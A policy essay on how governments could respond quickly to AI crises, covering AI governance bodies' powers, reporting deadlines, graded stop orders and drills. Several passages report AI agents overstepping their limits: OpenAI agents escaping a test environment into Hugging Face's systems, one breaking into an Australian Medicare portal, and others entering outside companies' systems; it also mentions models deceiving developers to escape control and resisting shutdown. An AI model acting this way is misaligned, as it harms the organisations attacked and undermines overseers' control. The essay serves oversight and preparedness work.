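Testing nearly 30 characteristics against two policies means running almost 60 tests. If none of the characteristics had any effect, about three would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. More than three did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A bigger problem is that the same countries tend to be rich, trusting, free and well governed, and 31 observations are too few to determine reliably which of these characteristics went with delay. Toshkov and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test.

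Governments copying each other reduces the effective sample further. The European model assumes that each government decided independently. If ten governments closed schools because one neighbour had, they provide less evidence about national characteristics than ten separate decisions would, so the results look more precise than they are. Cronert's larger sample helps, and the results held when any single country was left out. But Cronert compares only countries with the same date of first case, so each comparison involves few countries.

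Researchers could learn more by studying factors that changed within a country, such as a new health ministry or a reform of emergency powers, than by adding more national scores to the same models. They would also need to estimate true infections, perhaps from later deaths, instead of using confirmed cases.

The table rates the evidence that each factor made governments act faster in early 2020. "Contradicted" means the factor was associated with slower action or no gain in speed, though at least some researchers had expected a gain. "Untested" means these comparisons did not measure the factor, even if case studies did.

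| Factor | Comparisons between countries | Main evidence and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of SARS | Supported, weakly | Places that SARS hit in 2003 acted sooner, but most of them are close to Wuhan or have heavy traffic with it |
| Neighbours that have already acted | Supported | Sebhatu and colleagues and Curini and colleagues both found copying; neighbours also share outbreaks |
| Separate health ministry, medically trained minister | Supported in Europe only | One study of 31 countries; the ministry result is borderline |
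| Less expert influence on policy | Supported for school closures | Two data sets agree, but neither measured health experts' influence in 2020 |
| Democracy | Mixed | Faster worldwide, slower among rich countries |
| Centralised government | Mixed | Faster in Europe, no clear link worldwide |
| Spare hospital beds | Mixed | Faster in Europe, possibly slower worldwide |
| Government effectiveness | Contradicted for closures, supported for testing and tracing | Consistent across two studies, but better testing exaggerates the delay |
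| Preparedness scores and recent pandemic plans | Contradicted | Higher scores went with slower action, and recent plans with no gain; the same testing problem applies |
| Emergency powers written in advance | Untested | Case studies suggest that they helped but were seldom decisive |
| Spare laboratories and contact tracers | Untested | South Korea's testing is the best case, but its agency had also gained experience |
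| Avoiding threat rigidity | Untested | Surveys of managers give mixed results and did not measure speed |
| Freedom to improvise | Untested | Researchers mostly chose cases that had succeeded |
| Proposals drafted before the crisis | Untested | American telehealth fits the theory, but it is one case |

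## What AI governance bodies could do in a crisis at the end of 2026

If an AI system began causing serious harm, much of the official response would fall to bodies that governments have set up since 2023. Some are AI safety institutes, which study the risks of advanced models and test them, usually with the developers' consent. Others are regulators, which enforce legal duties and can fine companies or order them to act.

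| Body | What it must be told, and how soon | What it may order | Who decides | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Information, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law | Nothing | Ministers, under other laws | Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million |
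| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing by law | Nothing | Commerce secretary | Part of the federal standards agency |
| California's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nothing under the AI law | Attorney general can seek penalties in court | The state's existing disaster agency |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Incidents at public AI services | Registration and a security assessment before release | The administration | Can draw on the national emergency system |
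| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Nothing by law | Nothing | Lead minister under the crisis framework | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 |

### The EU AI Office: wide powers and a small unit

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has the widest written powers of these bodies. Providers of the most advanced models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026.

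Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

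The Commission may request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it may request a recall wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, these rules require less preparation for the more drastic step. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would probably limit this in practice.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. A simple majority of its members, or 31 people, must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Article 90 then allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter, but sets no deadline and does not require it to reply. The UK's SAGE and COBR had the same weakness in January 2020.

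Providers must also report serious incidents themselves. The act sets a vague deadline, "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, signed by most of the relevant providers, is more exact. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with other countries' rules. The code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and other periods for other harms.

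The first real test came in July 2026, just before the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao, 2026).

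The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their name suggests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as new. A month later the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that had hacked outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

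Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers those incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One plausible reason for doubt is that the act regulates models on the EU market, whereas the Hugging Face break-in began during a company's internal tests. A recall has a similar limit, because the company that made the model still has it after customers lose access.

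Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission was recruiting more in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The independent experts that Article 92 allows could add capacity quickly, as private laboratories did in South Korea, but only if the office has contracted them in advance.

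### The United Kingdom and the United States: testing by consent

The UK government founded its AI institute in November 2023 and placed it in the science and technology department. Developers agreed to let it test their models, often before release. The institute could tell ministers a lot about what a dangerous model can do, but it could not force a company to hand over a model or switch one off.

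Ministers would have to find that authority elsewhere, most obviously in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they chose not to use in 2020. The act requires that existing law might be inadequate, a condition that would be easier to meet for AI because there is no AI equivalent of the 1984 public health act. But the 2004 act also requires an emergency that threatens serious damage, and ministers facing a creeping crisis might disagree for weeks about whether it qualified.

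The American centre, CAISI, also works through agreements with developers and has no statute of its own. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given it one and had the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The White House still has considerable informal influence. Its "SI Force", a task force on superintelligence, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes a proposed requirement for approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Such pressure can work quickly because it doesn't require a new law. It is less dependable in a crisis, when a company might refuse and the government would have to show which law the company was breaking.

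### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

Congress has not set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents, but California and New York have. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

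A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law does not define the event as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that most of the states' definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The federal draft of June 2026 would have dropped the harm requirement but also left out deception. Under the state laws, a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers without hurting anyone may have nothing to report, even though near misses help officials recognise threats early.

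The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### China and Australia: AI inside general crisis plans

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. More detailed guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs while it runs.

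The guidelines are not binding, and most Chinese rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security more than with catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. China does have an advantage in speed, because providers of many public AI services must register and pass a security assessment before release, so the regulator already knows who they are. China also has an emergency system with settled roles, which officials have used for disasters and epidemics.

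Australia's crisis management framework is a policy document, not a statute. It names a lead minister and a coordinating agency for each kind of crisis, including cyber incidents. Naming them in advance should prevent the kind of confusion that slowed Swedish officials after the 2004 tsunami. But the framework gives the government no power over AI developers, and it cannot help until someone tells the lead agency about an incident.

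### Three bills before the US Congress

In early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models, but none was law. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version included a power to suspend the development or deployment of a model, but it would also have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

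Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent checkers, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. This could speed up a response, because an official who doubts a new model could withhold approval instead of having to make a case for blocking it, as the other bills require. Approval before release would help less with a model that is already in use or that its developer uses only internally.

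The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and let the commerce secretary block a release. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

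The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The government might therefore have the power to stop a model long before it had evaluators who could advise when to use that power. In 2020, slow recognition of the threat delayed governments more than missing powers did, which suggests that evaluation is the wrong part to delay.

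### How an AI agent's break-in took three months to reach the Australian government

In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the safeguards usual in public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health research institute, it broke into a statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

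In November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table combines the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents, with press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). All dates are in Australian time, so the table puts the breach on 19 June, although the prime minister gave the date as 18 June.

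| Date (2026) | Days since the breach | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's cybersecurity team reads the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
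| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator know |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Noticing the breach took 54 days, longer than any other step. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a search through billions of past runs. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but the published timeline shows it investigating only after the email arrived. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days, because such deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident, but a duty to monitor agents while they run might have done so. China's guidelines recommend similar monitoring for services offered to the public, but this agent was internal.

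OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It held a warning to the standard of proof that suits a final report. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour limit like New York's would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, and the EU code's five-day limit would have brought it forward by 24.

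No existing rule would clearly have had this effect. New York's law was not in force, and California's probably did not cover a breach that hurt nobody. A report under the EU code would have gone to Brussels. Australia needed a rule requiring developers to notify the organisation attacked and its country's government. Without one, it depended on goodwill, and Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September. That should worry the British and American institutes, which also depend on developers choosing to tell them things.

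The government also took days to act. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed before staff began to check whether the weakness was real. They told the signals agency only after confirming it, and people at the centre of government learned of it about four days later. A rule that any report of an AI agent breaking into a government system goes to the national coordinator within hours, confirmed or not, would have shortened the delay by about a week, and a false alarm would have done little harm.

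Obtaining authority caused no visible delay, because Services Australia could repair its own server without anyone's permission. If the agent had still been active, however, Australia would have had no dedicated AI safety law under which to demand OpenAI's records or order the company to stop the agent. The government would probably have had to ask OpenAI to cooperate, or rely on general criminal and cyber security law. Powers like those in Articles 91 and 93 of the EU's AI Act would fill that gap, provided they clearly covered models that a developer uses internally.

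Staff carried out the first repairs fairly quickly, starting by 14 September, before they had confirmed the weakness. But the agency took 12 days to accept the briefing and supporting evidence that OpenAI had offered in its first email. A named contact on each side, with a duty to speak within a day, would have shortened that delay more than any new power.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint is supported by the timeline, as 83 of the 95 days passed before the company sent its email. A more destructive attack would presumably have been noticed sooner, because the portal would have stopped working or patients would have complained. A quiet attack, which is closer to a creeping crisis, might not have been. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation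 in 2027. If that law sets only a reporting deadline, a similar breach could still go unnoticed for the first 54 days.

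## Designing an AI body that can act quickly

If Australia's 2027 law does more than set a reporting deadline, its drafters will have to decide what else an AI body needs to act fast. Legislators can write some of the factors behind a fast response into law. Others need yearly funding or come only from practice, and a few are almost impossible to supply.

| How to supply it | Factors | How an institution loses it |
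|---|---|---|
| By statute | Powers, triggers, reporting duties, default assumptions about evidence | The technology outgrows the wording |
| By budget | Spare staff, computing, contracts with outside experts | Finance ministries cut it in quiet years |
| By practice | Sense-making, delegation, improvisation, openness to bad news | Trained people leave |
| Hardly at all | Memory of an earlier disaster, a neighbour's example, leaders' willingness to act | People forget, or the next threat is different |

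A legal power is of little use if people have not practised using it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. Britain's War Book, the plan for putting the government on a war footing in 1939, rested on emergency powers and on earlier editions going back to 1911. In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason draws on the memoirs of a civil servant who helped prepare the book, and doubts that officials who had never seen it could simply activate it.

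Taiwan used its experience of SARS to write a statute, set up a command centre and design a drill. A country without such experience can partly make up for it by copying all three.

### Four proposals

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for the government's long-delayed AI bill to include emergency powers. Ministers could use them during a crisis to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. The think tank's report describes the UK's reliance on voluntary commitments as fragile, according to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. TIME counted 34 proposals in the report, including compulsory incident reports and regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told the magazine that ministers relying on old laws might find their powers have no effect when they need action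 within hours. Shaffer Shane proposes preparedness instead of regulating the models themselves, and accepts that more dangerous models will then be in wider use.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early American proposal, dealt more with how officials would learn of an emergency. It worked through three scenarios: a model that escapes control, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and a public model that helps people build biological weapons. In the first and third, the developer's employees saw the danger before anyone else. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why it mattered. The paper's ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by trained people, inspectors stationed inside companies and an office for AI emergencies.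 The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be a version of those inspectors.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, starts from the view that governments will not agree on binding international rules until a crisis forces them to. It therefore recommends that governments prepare for the policy window a crisis would open, with draft treaties in separate modules, a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes, and emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. The paper's precedent is an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted it years before countries adopted it in 2016. According to the paper, a crisis is likely to produce lasting rules mainly when it harms all the major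 powers alike, has a clear cause and falls in a field that already has working institutions. This is plausible, but it is based on only three main cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19.

In a fourth proposal, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer a method for choosing what to build first without predicting which crisis will come. They consider four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they choose three features with two possible values, such as intended or unintended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then list 65 capabilities a government might need, each combining a function with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters judge whether a scenario calls for the capability,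 whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent of scenarios and mobilising institutions in 4 per cent. Coordination seems nearly always useful but seldom sufficient on its own. The gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can handle more of the response.

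Mengesha and colleagues stress that these numbers are only illustrative. They did the rating themselves, covering 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. They deliberately set no triggers. Wasil and colleagues call for triggers, as do Wilkinson and colleagues, but in general terms. Someone still has to specify which official must do what, and on what evidence.

### Raising the alarm and grading the evidence

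In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped a break-in without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face knew about the attack, but OpenAI had the records that could explain it, so a governance body that hears from only the victim or only the developer may learn too little to act.

An AI body can rely on voluntary reports, require developers to report, or accept reports from anyone. Voluntary reporting preserves goodwill and needs no law. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers usually see the early signs of danger first and have the least reason to report them. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory ones, with powers to investigate. An open hotline catches what developers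 miss but produces more false alarms. It is probably best to require reports from developers and operators of critical services, provide a hotline for everyone else, and have one team compare all the reports.

The duty to report incidents should be in the statute itself. The European Commission reads the AI Act as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the guidelines containing this reading are not binding. A company could dispute them during a crisis.

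The next choice is how to decide which reports call for action. Numerical thresholds are easy to apply. Gomez and colleagues cite California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but these would miss much serious harm. Leaving the decision to an official's judgement covers every case, but it lets a hesitant official wait.

A third option is a short list of events that require action before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues propose a list of three: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Further tests sort other reports into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". One test groups small incidents that share a cause, such as the fake sexual images made with the Grok chatbot. No single image would have counted as a severe incident, but users were producing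 about 6,700 an hour at the peak. When Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They were testing their own scheme, and another team might have sorted some of the incidents differently.

Officials can use a list for minor first steps, but the most drastic orders call for judgement. The grades must also be selective. Britain's cyber security agency classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant" in its 2025 review, according to POST, Parliament's research office. If that label were enough to trigger an order, officials would be considering about four orders a week.

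### The order, its holder and its end

In June 2026 the United States government had no intermediate orders to give after someone reported a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public was without Fable 5 for 18 days.

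Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes remedies that become stricter as the risk grows. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards would require a repair and monitoring. A moderate risk of misuse would require narrower access and better records, and a dangerous capability with weak safeguards would require temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

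Somebody must also be able to carry out an order. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority for economic and social harms, and technical means for physical harms and for agents. A statute should therefore require companies to maintain working ways to stop their systems. Only seven of the forty laws and other instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements to do so.

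Officials can aim an order at an account, a model, a data centre or the network under attack. The narrowest order does the least harm, but it may leave an agent running elsewhere. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but finding one that has escaped may be impossible.

A minister who signs orders answers to parliament and can weigh effects outside the AI body's field, but may be asleep, travelling or in a dispute with the company. The head of a technical body can judge the evidence faster but has a weaker mandate. Dividing the power to sign by cost avoids most of this difficulty, with a duty officer signing cheap orders and a minister signing the most expensive. Each needs a deputy who takes over automatically if they don't reply within a fixed time. This rule also helps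 when a second emergency arrives during the first.

Rasser proposes an emergency review of up to 72 hours, then a temporary order, then a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, which is good protection against its remaining in force indefinitely. But 72 hours is too long to wait for a first step against an attack in progress, so orders that impose little burden should be issued first and reviewed afterwards.

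The order should also state the conditions for ending it. None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when a system may restart. Anthropic's models came back in stages, after the company trained a filter that blocked the reported method. If the original order had stated that condition, the company could have started work on the filter immediately.

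### Reserves and timed drills

Keeping one specialist on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Covering three specialisms (say, cyberattacks, biology and the models themselves) would take about 15 people, half of the roughly 30 staff that Rasser estimates work at the American centre, CAISI. An on-call rota is cheaper but adds perhaps an hour to the response time. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year, compared with some $30 million in total since 2024.

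The money would also let the body test models before a crisis. Rasser argues that reviewers could judge a reported flaw in 72 hours if they had already tested the model and only had to check one new claim. The body's reserve of computing should come from more than one supplier, because a company it may have to restrict could also be running its servers.

Drills show whether the rest of the design works. A tabletop discussion costs little and reveals confusion about roles. A live test, in which a company suspends a dummy account at three in the morning, also reveals missing phone numbers and switches that don't work. Organisers should record the times of the alarm, the decision, the signature and the shutdown, and publish at least the total time taken. Some drills should use false alarms so that staff also practise standing down. If the times don't improve from one year to the next, or the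 same three people always take part, the drills are probably too scripted to test the design.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a grid operator sees commands opening switches at two substations, and none of its staff sent them. The commands adapt to each countermeasure within seconds, which suggests an AI agent. A graded set of orders might look like this, with illustrative times.

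| Grade | Trigger | Order | Who signs | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | One credible report of an AI agent in a grid operator's network, with no harm needed | Developers and cloud companies keep their records and provide an engineer within 30 minutes | Duty officer | 7 days |
| Suspend | The operator confirms unauthorised commands, and records link them to a particular model or server | The companies suspend the linked accounts and servers within an hour | Director or deputy | 72 hours |
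| Withdraw | The attack continues after the suspension or reaches a second operator, and the evidence still points to the same model | The developer switches off the model's use as an agent, except for approved defenders and essential services | Minister, or the director after 30 minutes without a reply | 24 hours, renewable with written reasons |

Lawyers can draft the orders now and leave blanks for the names. The middle one might read: "Within one hour, [company] must suspend the accounts listed below and any others it finds the same user controls. It must preserve their records since [date] and confirm to the duty officer that it has done both. It may restore an account once the duty officer agrees that the account played no part in the attack. This order lapses after 72 hours."

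Officials can compare the two possible errors with a shorter version of the earlier act-or-wait calculation. Let p be the probability that a commercial model is driving a real attack. Suppose a real attack has a 30 per cent chance of causing a blackout in the next six hours, and a blackout would cost €1 billion. Suspending accounts costs €1 million and halves the chance of a blackout, while withdrawing the model costs €40 million and cuts it by four fifths.

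| Choice for the next six hours | Expected cost (€ million) | If p = 1% | If p = 10% | If p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmation | 300p | 3.0 | 30 | 150 |
| Suspend accounts | 1 + 150p | 2.5 | 16 | 76 |
| Withdraw the model | 40 + 60p | 40.6 | 46 | 70 |

With these figures, officials should suspend accounts once p exceeds about 0.7 per cent, and withdraw the model only above about 43 per cent. Waiting through a real attack costs €300 million on average, far more than either response to a false alarm. But false alarms recur, and twenty in a year would cost €20 million if officials suspended accounts each time, or €800 million if they withdrew the model.

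The result depends heavily on whether withdrawal works. If the attackers can switch to another company's model within minutes, withdrawal may reduce the danger no more than suspension does, and is then never worth its extra downsides. It could even help the attackers, because defenders use AI too. Hugging Face used AI agents in its own defence, and the American order of June 2026 took Mythos 5 away from the cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies for whom Anthropic had reserved it. An order to a developer also won't stop someone running a downloaded model on private machines. In that case, it is more useful to instruct the grid operator to disconnect the control systems from outside networks and run the substations by hand.

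### Where the comparison with pandemics weakens

Compulsory access matters more for an AI body than it did for most health agencies. In 2020 a government could test for the virus in its own laboratories, but the evidence of what an AI agent has done is mostly in company records. Companies also own the machines that officials would want to stop. South Korea depended on private firms too, but it could recruit more than twenty of them to make tests. If one developer's model is causing the harm, only that developer can supply the records.

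Some AI crises would also leave only hours to respond, whereas the pandemic left weeks. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. If it started from one machine and grew at a constant percentage rate, infections doubled about every 80 minutes, so a 12-hour delay meant roughly 450 times as many. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher halted the spread that evening by registering a web address. In a crisis this fast, a governance body can use only the powers, staff and contacts it already has, and it needs a way to hear from outsiders like that researcher.

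Other AI harms develop gradually, and for these the experience of February 2020 is a closer guide than WannaCry. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and no single event marks the start of such a problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it.

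In March 2020, most governments could watch what happened in Italy before deciding how to respond. An AI model is usually available in many countries at once, so there may be no early warning from another country. Incidents at other companies can partly replace that warning. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, recounts that after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered outside companies' systems. A rule could require every developer to search its own tests within days of a serious incident elsewhere.

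Unlike a virus, a capable AI agent can plan, and Perez warns that it may work around an attempt to stop it, so a drill should include a stop order that fails. But a company can restore a suspended model far more easily than a country can recover from months of closed schools, which makes a short precautionary suspension easier to justify.

### The case against strong standing powers

Governments abused emergency powers in 2020, and critics can cite the order of June 2026 as a newer example. It came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that seven weeks after the order, five senators were still asking what standards justify restricting a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping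 the Frontier* describes decisions about access to AI as moving out of open politics and into national security. The White House had also refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more companies, and *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports a concern that this sets a precedent.

Rasser replies that the government did all this without a statute designed for the purpose. A narrow law that required written reasons, deadlines and court review would restrain officials more than the present uncertainty does. That is persuasive only if the new law replaces the improvised routes. If those routes remain open, the government can choose whichever option has fewer limits, so the statute should allow officials to restrict a model in an emergency only under its terms.

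Capture by industry is harder to prevent, because an AI body will hire from the companies it oversees and depend on them for information. The June order reportedly began when Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary. Rasser's safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for leaders, public money instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators and a waiting period before officials may join a company. These safeguards would help, but the pool of experts is small and the waiting period will deter some of them from public service.

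The most practical objections are false alarms and harm to useful services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order and told the court that losing the models threatened its business. Rasser fears that unpredictable shutdowns will push foreign customers towards Chinese models. First steps that do little harm, automatic expiry and exemptions for essential services address much of these objections. A government could also compensate customers for false alarms, which would make officials consider the cost before signing an order. Because that cost might also make officials hesitate in a real attack, the money should come from a central fund rather than the body's own budget.
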